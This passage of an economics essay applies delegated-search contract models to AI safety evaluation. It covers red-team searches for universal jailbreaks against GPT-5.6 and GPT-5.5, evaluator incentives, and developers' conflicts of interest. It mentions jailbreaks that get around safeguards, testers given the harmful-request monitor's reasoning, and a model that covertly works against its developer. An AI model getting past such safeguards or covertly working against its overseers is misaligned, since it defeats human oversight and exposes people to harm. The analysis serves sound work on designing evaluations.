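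Commitment reduces postponement but doesn't eliminate it. If the example has a third round, the provider makes a low effort in the first round even under committed stopping, because it has two more chances. It starts to work hard in the second round, compared with the third under open-ended stopping. To get hard work in the first of three rounds, a committed client would have to pay about 12.7, which is more than an average acceptable solution is worth. Rahmani and Ramachandran report that commitment mitigates the effect of the deadline for any finite number of rounds. Still, a promise to stop at the first success probably won't produce much hard work at the beginning of a long project.

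### When commitment pays

According to Proposition 4, committed stopping is better for the client if the payment is high enough to make hard work worthwhile and the evaluation cost lies in an intermediate range. This range widens or stays the same as the provider becomes more capable.

If evaluation is very expensive, the client would rarely ask for another solution anyway. The provider knows this and works hard under either contract. In the example, this happens once an evaluation costs more than about 1.93. Open-ended stopping is then slightly better, because the client can still reject a barely acceptable solution. Above 2.5, the client never asks for another solution after an acceptable one, and the two contracts are identical.

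If evaluation is very cheap, a second attempt costs the client almost nothing, so the right to demand one is valuable. Whether it is valuable enough to make open-ended stopping better than committed stopping depends on the provider. With k = 10, committed stopping is better even if evaluation is free, but with k = 6, open-ended stopping is better as long as an evaluation costs less than about 0.10.

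Capability favors commitment, probably because an acceptable solution from a capable provider is worth a lot, so the client loses a lot if the deadline passes without one. Early hard work reduces that risk from 15% to 4%, and the gain from this grows faster with k than the value of the right to continue does. Rahmani and Ramachandran give a different explanation, that a highly capable provider is likely to deliver a very good first solution, so the client is unlikely to use its right to continue. But their own formulas imply that the client uses it more often when the provider is more capable, because the provider's next attempt is also more promising. Doubling k to 20 in the example raises the chance that the client asks for more after an acceptable solution from 80% to 90%.

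### If the client can also choose the payment

So far the payment has been fixed, as it may be when a client has a set budget. If the client can choose the payment, it has another way to influence effort, and the case for commitment in the example is considerably weaker. The client does best to offer only about 2.91 instead of 5. That is just enough to make the provider work hard in the second round if the first one fails. The provider makes a low effort in the first round under both contracts, so the client gains nothing from the promise. It earns about 5.35 with open-ended stopping and about 5.15 with committed stopping.

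Commitment can still leave the client better off when the client wants hard work from the start. Rahmani and Ramachandran give a case with an evaluation cost of 2.5 and a capability of k = 12, where evaluation is so expensive that the client would like to finish in one round. Their formulas imply that a committed client pays about 4.55 and earns about 4.16, while an open-ended client pays about 4.88 for the same effort and earns about 3.87. If the evaluation cost is only 0.5, commitment is better in a narrow band of capability, from about k = 19 to k = 21, and by less than 1%.

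They call the extra payment under open-ended stopping a flexibility premium. Proposition 8 shows that, for any given pattern of effort, the client pays at least as much under open-ended stopping as under committed stopping. The two payments are equal when the client wants low effort first and high effort only after a failure, which is why the promise saved no money in the example above.

To find out how often commitment works better, Rahmani and Ramachandran generated 10,000 random combinations of costs, chances of success and capability, and let the client choose the best payment in each.

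| Better contract for the client | Share of cases | Average gain over the other contract |
|---|---|---|
| Committed stopping | 18.41% | 10.32% |
| Open-ended stopping | 61.83% | 7.64% |
| No difference | 19.76% | None |

The paper emphasizes that a wrong choice loses more profit when commitment is better. This is true per case, but open-ended stopping is better more than three times as often. Averaged over all 10,000 cases, a client that always kept the right to continue could raise its profit by about 1.9% by switching whenever commitment was better. A client that always committed itself could gain about 4.7% by switching whenever open-ended stopping was better. Clients who know nothing about their situation would therefore do better with open-ended stopping. How often each option is better depends on the ranges from which the random numbers came, and nobody knows whether real projects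 are spread over those ranges in the same way.

In this exercise, committed stopping lowers the average payment both in the projects where it is the better contract and in those where open-ended stopping is better. Where committed stopping was best, clients paid 3.24 on average and would have paid 3.40 under open-ended stopping. Where open-ended stopping was best, they paid 1.56 and would have paid 1.39 under committed stopping. Comparing only 3.24 with 1.56 would wrongly suggest that commitment raises payments, because the two groups contain different projects, and commitment tends to be the better contract where effort is expensive to buy.

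### Building on earlier solutions

In the basic model each attempt starts from scratch, but designers often improve on their last draft, which seems to favor a client that can ask for more. Rahmani and Ramachandran test this by adding a fraction α of the best earlier solution's quality to the next one. If α is 0, nothing carries over, and if it is 1, the provider builds on all of the earlier quality.

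Committed stopping can still be better for any value of α (Proposition 5), but as α rises, both ends of the range of evaluation costs where it is better move up. When evaluation is cheap, open-ended stopping is better more often because the client gains more from asking for an improved version. When evaluation is expensive, committed stopping is better more often, because under open-ended stopping the client becomes keener to continue even after a good first solution. The provider anticipates this and works less hard on the first draft, so the client may have to pay for two expensive evaluations before it gets anything good.

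The paper reports that its main conclusions also hold under three other changes: a higher bar for what counts as acceptable, a provider that becomes more capable from one round to the next, and a fee for each round on top of the final payment. The fee result calls for some caution, because the difference between the contracts in the two-round example comes entirely from the 0.4 that the provider has to spend on an extra round without extra pay. A fee of 0.4 per round would cover that cost and remove the difference. It would do so by raising the final payment needed to get early effort under committed stopping, since a provider that finishes early would lose the next fee. Under either contract, the final payment would then have to be above about 6.55 to produce hard work in the first round.

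The result depends heavily on the assumption that the provider must make at least a low effort whenever the client asks for another solution. If the provider could meet such a request with almost no work, say by changing the colors and sending the design back, it would have little reason to avoid one. The contracts would then lead to nearly the same effort in the first round, though the client would also gain less from asking for another solution.

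The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the provider can choose only between two levels of effort, so a small change in its incentives can switch it from one to the other. In the example, success in the first round is worth 3 under one contract and 2.68 under the other, and the cut-off of 2.91 happens to lie between them. If effort could vary smoothly, a difference that small would probably change effort by less. The second assumption is that the payment is fixed. A provider that earned more for better solutions would have a reason to keep working hard after finding an acceptable one. Rahmani and Ramachandran leave more sophisticated payment schemes, combined with a well-chosen acceptance criterion, to future research.

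### Evidence from practice and the laboratory

The article draws on a survey of innovation professionals. Most said their projects "often" or "always" had strict deadlines. Their answers also indicated that providers regularly vary their effort during a project. In the example, low effort is about 31% as likely to succeed as hard work, which is close to the average respondents reported.

These answers support the two assumptions that separate the model from earlier theory, deadlines and adjustable effort. They don't test the prediction that providers work harder early on if the client promises to stop. The article also cites a 1988 study by Gersick, which found that teams change how they work as a deadline approaches. But ordinary procrastination would also produce a late rush, so a rush isn't evidence that the contract made any difference. A test on real contracts would have to compare the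 effort or the quality of first drafts on similar projects, some with committed stopping and some with open-ended stopping. Rahmani and Ramachandran call for more empirical tests and experiments.

No published laboratory experiment seems to have tested their model directly. The closest, reported in *Do Teams Procrastinate?* (Goerg, Kube and colleagues, 2016), is older and concerns teams. Two people worked on a project for a limited number of periods and were paid only if they finished it successfully. The chance of success depended on the effort of both. In some treatments, only one person could choose their effort, and the experimenters fixed the other's, either in every period or only shortly before the deadline.

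When the partner worked only near the deadline, some participants also postponed their effort, which resembled strategic delay. But the other treatments suggested that they were responding to their partner, out of concern for fairness or something like it, rather than calculating the value of waiting. This is weak evidence against the 2021 model, which relies entirely on that calculation. It doesn't refute the model, because a lone provider has no partner to imitate or resent, and a company that plans its staffing may calculate more carefully than a student in a laboratory.

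The evidence is better for the more basic premise that hidden effort responds to payment for results. In Hoppe and Schmitz's large laboratory experiment, *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, participants negotiated their own contracts. When effort was hidden, it depended crucially on whether the contract could tie pay to the outcome. Each game was played only once, so participants could not postpone anything to a later round.

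Later theory also finds reasons for delay. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) analyzes teams that don't know how much work a breakthrough will take, and finds both free-riding and a last-minute rush. *The When and How of Delegated Search* (Zorc, Tsetlin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fee for each period plus a bonus for success that falls over time on a schedule fixed in advance. In the two-round example, a falling bonus would reduce the value of the second chance, which causes the postponement. If success paid 5 in the first round and 4 in the second, the second chance would be worth 1.2 instead of 2. Early success would be worth 3.8 under committed stopping and at least 3.4 under open-ended stopping, so the provider would work hard from the start under both.

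## Does telling the searcher how its results were judged raise effort?

A client that keeps the right to ask for more can tell the agency that its first commercial passed but that it would like to see another, or it can ask for another without saying whether the first passed. Rahmani and Ramachandran's 2016 draft compares open-ended stopping with and without feedback. Without feedback, the provider hears nothing until the client stops and uses one of the provider's solutions.

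Committed stopping gives feedback automatically, because a request for another solution tells the provider that the last one failed.

The draft is labeled "preliminary", and Rahmani and Ramachandran's 2021 article does not cover silence, so the results on silence call for more caution than those on commitment.

### What a silent client gains

With feedback, the provider eases off after a success and works hard after a failure. Under silence, it has to guess which has happened. Let q be the chance that its first solution was acceptable and s the chance that the client stops at an acceptable solution. When the client asks for another, the chance that the provider has nothing acceptable yet is

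b = (1 − q) / (1 − q × s)

In the two-round example from the previous section, hard work costs 1.6 more than low effort and raises the chance of success by 0.55, and the payment is 5. But success in the second round only matters to the provider if the first round failed. Hard work is therefore worthwhile if b × 0.55 × 5 is more than 1.6, so b must be above about 0.58.

A provider that made a low effort in the first round has b = 0.76, so it works hard in the second, even if it has already succeeded without knowing it. The client can therefore expect more from the second attempt, so it stops only if the first solution is worth at least 27.7, compared with 16.1 when it gives feedback. Rahmani and Ramachandran prove that a client that gives no feedback always sets a cut-off at least as high as that of a client that does (their Proposition 8).

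| | Committed | Open-ended with feedback | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the first round | High | Low | Low |
| Effort in the second round after a success | No second round | Low | High |
| Chance of an acceptable solution by the deadline | 96% | 85% | 85% |
| Expected number of rounds | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| Provider's expected profit | 2.40 | 2.27 | 1.88 |
| Client's expected profit | 4.20 | 3.58 | 4.25 |

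In this example, the client is no more likely to get an acceptable solution with silence than with feedback. Silence is better only because, in the quarter of projects where the first attempt succeeds, the provider doesn't know this and works hard on a second.

The client gains only about 0.05, or 1%, from silence compared with committed stopping. A silent client pays for almost two evaluations on average, so the gain disappears if an evaluation costs 0.57 instead of 0.50. It also disappears if the provider's capability k is above about 15 instead of 10. The provider earns 0.52 less under silence than under committed stopping, so a provider with other offers might turn the job down. Together the two sides earn about 6.6 under committed stopping and 6.1 under silence.

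Silence also looks worse if the client can choose the payment, because a provider that may already have succeeded needs a larger reward to keep working hard, about 3.82 instead of 2.91. At the best payment for each arrangement, the client earns about 5.26 with silence, 5.15 with committed stopping and 5.35 with open-ended stopping and feedback.

### Does silence bring effort forward?

Rahmani and Ramachandran also claim that silence reduces procrastination, which goes further than the example supports. In the draft, the provider can choose any level of effort between a minimum and 1, and the cost rises with the square of effort. Two rounds at 0.5 therefore cost less in total than one at 0.2 and one at 0.8. A provider that will be told whether it failed can save its effort until it knows more is needed. Under silence, it has a reason to spread its effort more evenly.

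They prove part of this. In the second round, a provider that isn't told how its results were judged works no harder than one that knows it failed, and at least as hard as one that knows it succeeded (Proposition 9). For the first round, they rely on numerical examples in which the ratio of second-round to first-round effort is lowest when the provider is told nothing. But this ratio can fall because the provider works less in the second round, even if it works no harder in the first.

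The draft's other argument is that early hard work makes a silent client easier to satisfy, because the client expects less effort in the second round and so accepts a lower-quality first solution. This is doubtful, because the client can't see how hard the provider worked and can respond only to the effort it expects. The draft's calculation nevertheless lets the lowest quality the client will accept change with the provider's actual effort.

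In the two-round example, the provider's best choice depends on whether the client can see its early effort. If the cut-off stays at 27.7 regardless of what the provider does, starting with low effort earns the provider 1.88, and working hard first and easing off later earns 1.87. If the client could see the early hard work and lowered its cut-off to 16.1, working hard first would earn 1.91. So silence about how results were judged may bring effort forward when effort becomes steeply more expensive or when the client can observe some of it, but not in general.

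### When the draft favors silence or commitment

The draft compares the client's profits numerically across a range of problem difficulties and provider skill levels. Silence earns the client more than feedback when the problem is hard, because the client then mainly needs at least one acceptable solution and can't risk wasting the first round. Feedback earns more when the problem is easy and the provider is very skilled. Such a provider expects its first attempt to succeed, so if it hears nothing, it assumes it did and makes less effort, which badly hurts the client if the attempt failed.

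The draft is inconsistent about provider skill. Its introduction recommends silence for complex projects with more capable providers, but its later discussion says clients with very skilled providers should give feedback. The draft also never compares the client's profits under silence and under commitment.

According to the draft, commitment does better than open-ended stopping with feedback when the provider is highly skilled or the problem is hard. For extremely hard problems the two are the same, because the client would stop at any acceptable solution anyway. Rahmani and Ramachandran also prove that commitment brings at least as much first-round effort if and only if the fee for each round is too small to cover the cost of minimum effort. If the fee more than covers that cost, the provider welcomes an extra round and does not need the commitment.

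This condition raises a problem for the draft's numerical comparison. Its stated fee is 0.2 per round, while minimum effort costs only about 0.03. Under the draft's formulas, open-ended stopping would then produce at least as much early effort as commitment and leave the client at least as well off. The calculation presumably used a higher minimum effort, as another of the draft's examples does. The 2021 article is more reliable support for commitment.

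### If the client wants effort for its own sake

The client in these models wants a good solution and cares about effort only as a means to it. A party that commissions a safety evaluation may want the effort itself, since a clean result means little without it. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2024), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study a principal (the party that pays) who wants as much work as possible for the money. The principal can't see whether the agent is working, only whether the agent has succeeded, which can happen at most once. It chooses both the rewards and what to tell the agent.

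They prove that the best policy has at most two phases. In the first, the agent works without feedback. In the second, the principal reports a success immediately and the agent stops. The phase without feedback comes first because a large reward late in the project would tempt the agent to pause and wait for it, so the principal would have to raise all the earlier rewards.

Suppose that each unit of work is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent c, and that success arrives at a constant rate λ while the agent works. Their conditions then give a silent phase of length

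t* = (1/λ) × ln[(1 − c)/c]

If a day's work is worth $1,000 and costs the agent $200, and success takes ten days of work on average, the silent phase lasts about 14 days. The agent has a 75% chance of succeeding in that time. A success earns $8,000 during the silent phase and $2,000 after it. If a day's work costs more than half of what it is worth, silence is too expensive and the principal should give full feedback from the start.

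*Moral hazard* is more severe here than in most workplaces because the principal learns almost nothing about the agent's work. But David Maister described a similar pattern in professional firms, where partners withhold information about performance from junior staff to prolong their trial period. Maister advised against this because it can discourage the strongest performers. Ely and colleagues reply that withholding the information can benefit the firm if it raises the rewards to match.

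*Information Design of a Delegated Search* reaches a similar result for a searcher that can go back to its earlier finds. Under the best policy, the principal gives no information up to a cut-off period. It then sets a standard for each period, gradually lowering it, and the search stops once the best find meets the standard.

Withholding feedback is less attractive when several people compete. In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues find that the best contest keeps entrants fully informed of their own successes and runs in cycles of fixed length. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, the successful entrants share the prize equally. Otherwise, the organizer announces that nobody has succeeded and restarts the contest. A commissioning party that hires one evaluator for a month may therefore need a different feedback policy from one that offers a prize to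 many evaluators.

### The case for feedback

The models in which silence works better assume that the searcher knows what to do but may not make the effort. But searchers also have to choose where to look. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) gives the agent three options in each of two periods: shirk, use a familiar method, or explore a new one with an unknown chance of success. Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can keep the new method when it works and return to the old one when it fails. If only the principal can see whether the new method worked, the principal has to tell the agent.

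For example, suppose a familiar method succeeds 50% of the time, and a new method is equally likely to have a success rate of 80% or 10%. An agent that uses the familiar method twice expects 1.00 successes. An agent that tries the new method first and learns the result expects 1.05, because it can switch back after a failure. Without feedback, it would expect 0.95 from trying the new method once and 0.90 from using it twice, so it would do better to use only the familiar method.

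Manso also finds that when the agent only has to repeat familiar work, the principal should withhold feedback. An agent that learns how it is doing can adjust its effort accordingly, so the principal has to pay more to rule out each way of slacking. His results therefore support the theory of silence for routine effort but contradict it for exploration.

In the 2016 draft, each new solution is independent of the last, so the provider learns from feedback only whether it can reduce its effort. If feedback also helped the provider improve its next solution, the comparison could reverse. In the two-round example, open-ended stopping with feedback would be as good for the client as giving no feedback if feedback made an acceptable second solution only about 11% more valuable on average, and a larger gain would make it better.

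Experiments on related questions help only a little. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, by Ederer and Manso, reports a laboratory experiment in which people could explore or stick with what they knew. They innovated more and performed better when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they received fixed wages or standard performance pay. This supports Manso's theory of rewards, but the treatments differed in pay rather than feedback.

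The draft also cites Wooten and Ulrich's field experiments on feedback in innovation tournaments. It groups them with research in which entrants learn from feedback how they compare with others. Those entrants might work harder to beat a rival or give up because they are far behind, but neither reason applies to an evaluator working alone. An experiment closer to the theory would give lone searchers the same task and pay, tell only some of them that they had already succeeded, and measure how hard they searched afterwards.

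### Withholding how much work remains

A searcher may also want to know how far its results are from the target. In the draft, making the target harder eventually reduces effort in both rounds. With the draft's parameters, raising the target for an acceptable solution from 3 to 8 under committed stopping cuts first-round effort from about 0.43 to 0.18 and second-round effort from about 0.55 to 0.20. A client might therefore want to hide how hard the task is.

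*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies how a principal that knows a task's difficulty should reveal it to an agent. The best policy first makes the agent optimistic enough to start. If the task is hard, the agent learns this only after it has done enough work that it will choose to finish, even though it would never have started had it known the difficulty at the outset.

This can work on an agent that understands the policy. Suppose an easy task takes five days, a hard one takes ten, and the reward is worth six days of work. An agent that knows the task is hard won't start, but one that learns this after five days will continue, because only five days of work remain. An agent that doesn't know the difficulty is willing to start if the chance of an easy task is at least 80%. If only two in three tasks are easy, the principal can reveal half of the hard ones at the outset.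 When the principal reveals nothing, the chance of an easy task is then exactly 80%, so the agent is willing to start.

The agent breaks even on average in this example, but whenever the task turns out to be hard, it works ten days for a reward worth six days of work. An evaluator that experienced this might refuse the next contract or ask for more money. The policy also requires the principal to admit that a task is hard as often as it promised to, which the agent may find difficult to check.

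### Feedback in AI evaluation

All the arguments for withholding feedback assume that the evaluator is rewarded for success. An evaluator on a flat fee, with no other reason to care about what it finds, would make little effort with or without feedback. The public letter on embedded evaluators opposes any payment that depends on findings, so evaluators may often have no financial reward for success. Reputation can reward them instead. An evaluator that becomes known for the most serious flaw it finds still has something to gain after its first qualifying failure, so learning that it has found one is less likely to make it relax.

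Feedback on validity tells the evaluator whether a finding is real. Evaluators can often see this for themselves, for example when a model gives instructions it should have refused. Ely and colleagues analyze an agent that sometimes learns on its own that it has succeeded. The silent phase lasts just as long, but the principal benefits less from it because the agent stops sooner on average. Withholding feedback on validity therefore probably helps little in AI evaluation. It can also do harm, because an evaluator that combines several weaknesses into one attack needs to know that each is real.

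Telling an evaluator only about its invalid findings would help the commissioning party only briefly. A searcher that knows it has failed works hardest, but an evaluator that always hears about its invalid findings will take silence as approval. A developer that repairs a flaw during the engagement also reveals its judgment, even if it has agreed not to share it.

Severity is harder for evaluators to judge, because it depends on how people use the system and what other protections it has. Feedback on severity can steer them toward failures that matter, much as feedback in Manso's model tells an agent which method to keep. But it can also narrow their search. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an agent who has two tasks and alone knows which takes less effort. If the agent knows how the principal will reward each task, it concentrates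 on the easier one. Keeping the reward weights secret reduces this but exposes the agent to more risk, for which it will probably want compensation.

An evaluator told that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) count as severe may produce twenty variants of one and never examine how the system handles private data. One way to limit this is to describe the harm that made a finding serious without giving points for each type of attack. The evaluator can then look for other ways to cause the same harm.

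An evaluator that is told how far it is from the pass criterion knows whether it has found enough. The argument that feedback leads to slacking is strongest here, at least if the evaluator earns its reward by reaching the criterion. But this feedback is hard to withhold when a precise criterion is fixed in advance. If the contract says that a system fails when an attack works on more than half of 200 listed requests, the evaluator can run the requests and count. In Rahmani and Ramachandran's draft, the provider also knows the criterion, but only the client can measure how good a solution is. Commissioning parties can withhold the result only to the extent that the criterion leaves something for them to judge, and leaving more to their judgment weakens their advance commitment.

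The developer's own test results are also a kind of feedback, although they concern someone else's search. They can save an evaluator from repeating work and point it to places where the system nearly failed. They can also discourage it, because a long list of tests that found no problems suggests there is little left to find. An evaluator that starts from the developer's list may look only where the developer has already looked, which is why the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted to do some analysis of their own first. A contract could require the developer to withhold its results at first and release them later, so that evaluators can compare them with their own findings and spend the remaining time on the gaps.

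## What changes when the search is for failures?

The insurance company and the advertising agency it hired both wanted a good commercial. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator looks for a failure that may not exist, and the company paying for the search may hope the evaluator finds none. Much of the theory of delegated search still applies, but a promise to stop at the first acceptable result becomes less useful.

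### From solutions to failures

Most terms in Rahmani and Ramachandran's model have a counterpart in a safety evaluation, but two of them change in important ways.

| Search for a solution | Search for a failure |
|---|---|
| An acceptable solution | A qualifying failure |
| The quality of a solution | The severity of a failure |
| The client pays to learn how good a solution is | The commissioning party pays to confirm a finding and judge its severity |
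| Any round can succeed | A round can succeed only if there is a failure to find |
| The client uses only the best solution | Every failure left in the system can do harm |

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI judged findings in two steps that resemble the distinction between acceptability and quality. It asked four private red-teaming organizations to look for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with many different forbidden requests. To qualify, an attack had to work on several test requests. OpenAI then put the qualifying attacks through longer tests, because it was most worried about attacks that would help someone carry out a long series of steps.

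When evaluators search for failures, it can be hard to confirm that they have found one. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent up to 45 minutes each trying to make language models behave harmfully. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. If each success had earned a fixed reward, counting the ambiguous attempts as successes would have raised their total pay by 27%. An evaluator who is rewarded for successes will want to know beforehand how the commissioning party treats ambiguous cases.

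The last row of the table weakens the case for stopping early. In the original model, an insurer needs only one commercial, so the second-best has no value. But a system with two serious failures is usually more dangerous than a system with one, and fixing the worse failure may leave the other in place. Further search is therefore more valuable for failures than for commercials. The exception is when the commissioning party only has to decide whether to release the system as it stands, because one qualifying failure is enough to settle that.

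### Two rules that people call a pass mark

A "pass mark" can be a rule for ending a search or a rule for interpreting its result. Under committed stopping, the search ends and the evaluator earns its reward when it finds the first qualifying failure. Under a clean-period rule, the system passes if the evaluator finds no qualifying failure in an agreed period, such as three weeks. A contract can combine the two. Even on its own, committed stopping needs a time limit, because the search would never end if the system had no qualifying failures.

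Committed stopping gives the evaluator a reason to work hard early, since a quick finding frees it for other work. But the first failure it finds is likely to be the easiest to find, which may not be the worst. Suppose a system has one moderate failure and one severe failure, and each day the evaluator has a 50% chance of finding the moderate one and a 10% chance of finding the severe one. Under committed stopping, the search lasts 1.8 days on average, and the evaluator has only an 18% chance of finding the severe failure. If it worked at the same pace for ten days regardless of what it found, that chance would be 65%.

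The commissioning party can avoid much of this loss by having the developer repair each failure and then restarting the search. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, it reported universal jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and testing began again, whereas a single committed search would have ended with the first jailbreak. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round up to the launch and expected further testing to find similar ones.

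A clean-period rule keeps the evaluator working for the whole period, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to search carefully. An evaluator on a flat fee earns the same whether or not it is careful, and a careless search is more likely to end in a pass. A developer that wants a pass may therefore be satisfied with a careless search.

OpenAI used both rules in a public bounty for GPT-5.5, rewarding the first finding and fixing the length of the search. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that the company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that worked on all five biological safety questions, with smaller awards for partial success. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. If nobody wins such a prize, the public still doesn't know how many people tried seriously.

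### The smallest reward that makes careful search worthwhile

Suppose an evaluator has one round and earns a reward R if it finds a qualifying failure. As in the two-round example, a careful search costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and a careless one costs 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.25, but now only if there is a failure to find. The evaluator believes that the system has a qualifying failure with probability 0.3. Its expected profit is then

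careful: 0.3 × 0.8 × R − 2

careless: 0.3 × 0.25 × R − 0.4

The careful search is at least as profitable if

R ≥ extra cost of effort / (chance that a failure exists × gain in detection)

which is 1.6 / (0.3 × 0.55), or about 9.7. In the original model, where every round can succeed, a reward of about 2.91 was enough to bring hard work in the last round. The evaluator needs more than three times as much because 70% of the time there is nothing to find, however hard it looks.

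A fixed fee doesn't affect this calculation, since the evaluator receives it either way. The reward can include anything the evaluator gains from a finding, such as reputation or professional satisfaction. The extra work takes effort as well as money for wages. In the study with 20 participants, effort received the highest of six workload ratings, and one participant asked to stop ten minutes early.

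The probability in the formula is the evaluator's own belief, which may differ from the commissioning party's. If a developer convinces the evaluator that the chance of a failure is only 5%, the necessary reward rises from 9.7 to about 58. A developer can therefore weaken a search, without restricting it, by giving the evaluator good and possibly honest reasons to think the system is safe.

The formula also gives the amount of extra work a reward justifies. With these probabilities, the chance that careful work finds a failure that less careful work would miss is 0.3 × 0.55, or 16.5%. A $25,000 prize therefore justifies about $4,100 of extra work, or 27 hours at $150 an hour. This estimate is for someone searching alone. In a public bounty, another researcher may find the failure first, so the prize justifies less work from each person.

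### Why effort fades when nothing turns up

If one careful round finds nothing, the chance that a failure is present falls from 0.30 to about 0.08 by Bayes' rule. The extra cost of another careful round is still 1.6, but it is much less likely to find a failure, so the necessary reward rises to 1.6 / (0.079 × 0.55), or about 37.

The next table continues the calculation and adds an evaluator that starts out 95% sure that the system has a qualifying failure.

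| Careful rounds without a finding | Chance of a failure, starting from 0.30 | Reward needed | Chance of a failure, starting from 0.95 | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 9.7 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 37 | 0.79 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 173 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 851 | 0.13 | 22 |

A careful round misses one failure in five, so once a failure has become unlikely, each further empty round multiplies the reward needed to make another careful round worthwhile by almost five. If the reward stays at 20, an evaluator that starts with a 0.30 probability of a failure and finds nothing in one careful round will not want to search carefully again. Even a careless second round would cost 0.4 and return slightly less on average, so the evaluator does best to stop or, if the contract requires it to continue, to do as little as possible.

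The numbers hold only if every round has an independent 80% chance of finding the failure. If the evaluator repeats much the same tests, a second empty round is weaker evidence, so belief that the failure exists should fall more slowly. But repeating the tests is also less likely to find anything, so the evaluator has even less reason to do it carefully.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2013) analyzes the general problem, in which an agent works on a project that may be impossible and the principal can't see whether the agent is working. In the paper's example, Netflix hires a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, and nobody knows whether this can be done in the time available. Another period of work is worthwhile only if its expected value is at least its cost. That expected value is the chance that the project is possible, multiplied by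 the chance of success in that period if it is, and by the value of success. The chance that the project is possible falls with every unsuccessful period.

They also show that a more able agent should sometimes give up sooner. An able agent is more likely to succeed in any period if the project is possible, but its failures are also stronger evidence that the project is impossible. Suppose each round of search costs an evaluator 2 and a finding earns 30. If a failure exists, a more skilled evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting it in each round, and a less skilled one has a 40% chance. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that a failure exists. The skilled evaluator should then stop after one empty round and the other after two. The shorter search is still more likely to find a failure if there is one, with an 80% chance compared with 64% for the longer search.

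Halac and colleagues point out that a larger bonus next period gives the agent more reason to shirk now, which is a problem for contracts that respond to falling belief by raising the reward after each empty round. If the reward were 9.7 in the first round and 37 in the second, an evaluator would expect a profit of about 0.6 from searching carefully in both rounds, but about 5.1 from searching carelessly in the first and carefully in the second. An evaluator that found a failure in the first round would be tempted to keep it secret until the second, so any contract that responds to falling belief must also deal with this temptation.

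### Does a promise to stop still bring effort forward?

Falling belief limits how much careful work an evaluator will do, but the careful work doesn't necessarily come first. With two rounds, a belief of 0.30 and committed stopping, the evaluator can choose among four plans. It needs the second round only if the first finds nothing.

| First round | Second round | Chance of finding a failure | Expected cost |
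|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careless | 13.1% | 0.77 |
| Careless | Careful | 25.5% | 2.25 |
| Careful | Careless | 25.5% | 2.30 |
| Careful | Careful | 28.8% | 3.52 |

If the reward is below about 12, the evaluator does best to search carelessly in both rounds. Between 12 and about 38.5, it does best to search carelessly in the first round and carefully in the second. Above 38.5, it does best to search carefully in both. So a reward of 9.7, which is just enough for a careful search when there is only one round, is too small for a careful search in either round when there are two.

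The evaluator prefers to leave the careful round until last because a low-effort search may find the failure first and make the careful round unnecessary. But waiting saves only about 0.05 on average, so a slight preference for finishing early would reverse the order. The limit on total careful work is more robust. With a reward of 20, an evaluator never gains from more than one careful round, however many rounds the contract allows.

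If the client can demand another round even after a qualifying failure, the reward needed for two careful rounds rises from 38.5 to at most 40.5. The promise to stop therefore reduces the required reward by at most about 5%. In the original model, where success is always possible, the promise would reduce it by about 30%, from 6.55 if the client always asked for more to 4.55. The promise saves up to 2 in both cases, but that is a smaller share of the larger reward.

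The two models agree when a failure certainly exists. If the evaluator is 95% sure that one exists, the promise reduces the reward needed from at most 7.3 to 5.3, or about 27%. Rahmani and Ramachandran's result therefore applies fairly well to a search for failures that almost every system has, but poorly to a search for rare ones.

### If the developer hopes for a clean result

Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation should halt the development of an AI system, and certain deployments, if evaluations show that the system is sufficiently likely to be dangerous. Under such a rule, a finding of danger could cost the developer months of revenue. If the developer also chooses the evaluator for its next model, the evaluator may expect to lose business by reporting one.

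Call the expected value of that lost business B. The evaluator's net gain from a finding is then R − B, so the necessary reward rises by B. Suppose the next contract would bring in a profit of 20, and a serious finding reduces the evaluator's chance of getting it by 25 percentage points. B is then 5, and the reward needed for one careful round rises from 9.7 to 14.7. An evaluator on a flat fee, with no reputation to gain, would lose B by finding something. A finding could also win the evaluator work with other clients, such as regulators or insurers, which would make B smaller or negative.

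Developers don't always want evaluators to fail. OpenAI set up its bounty to attract people who could break its safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it also gave its four testing organizations information that real attackers wouldn't have: the reasoning of the model that monitors for harmful requests, and real-time reports of how OpenAI's filters had classified their attempts. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all the findings from these organizations before launch.

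A developer probably welcomes a failure that it can repair in a few days without telling anyone. It has much less reason to welcome one that it can't repair, or that an evaluator will publish before the release. Universal jailbreaks are often the first kind of failure because a developer can change its filters quickly. Fixing a model that covertly works against its developer might take months of retraining, so a developer's enthusiasm for jailbreak testing is weak evidence of how it would receive such a finding.

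Even a developer that wants to find failures may order too little searching, because other people bear much of the harm. Let H be the total harm from a missed failure. By the same calculation as before, for society one careful round is worth its extra cost if H is above 9.7. But for a developer that bears only 10% of the harm, the round is worth it only if H is above 97.

A developer might bear little of the damage from a cyberattack that uses its model. The attacks OpenAI says it fears most include intrusions into industrial control systems, flaws in widely used software that would let an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Most of the victims might never have used OpenAI's models. Legal liability or a damaged reputation would shift some of the loss back to the company. Without that, a developer would still have reason to pay for too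 few hours of searching, even if it could watch the evaluator work through every hour.

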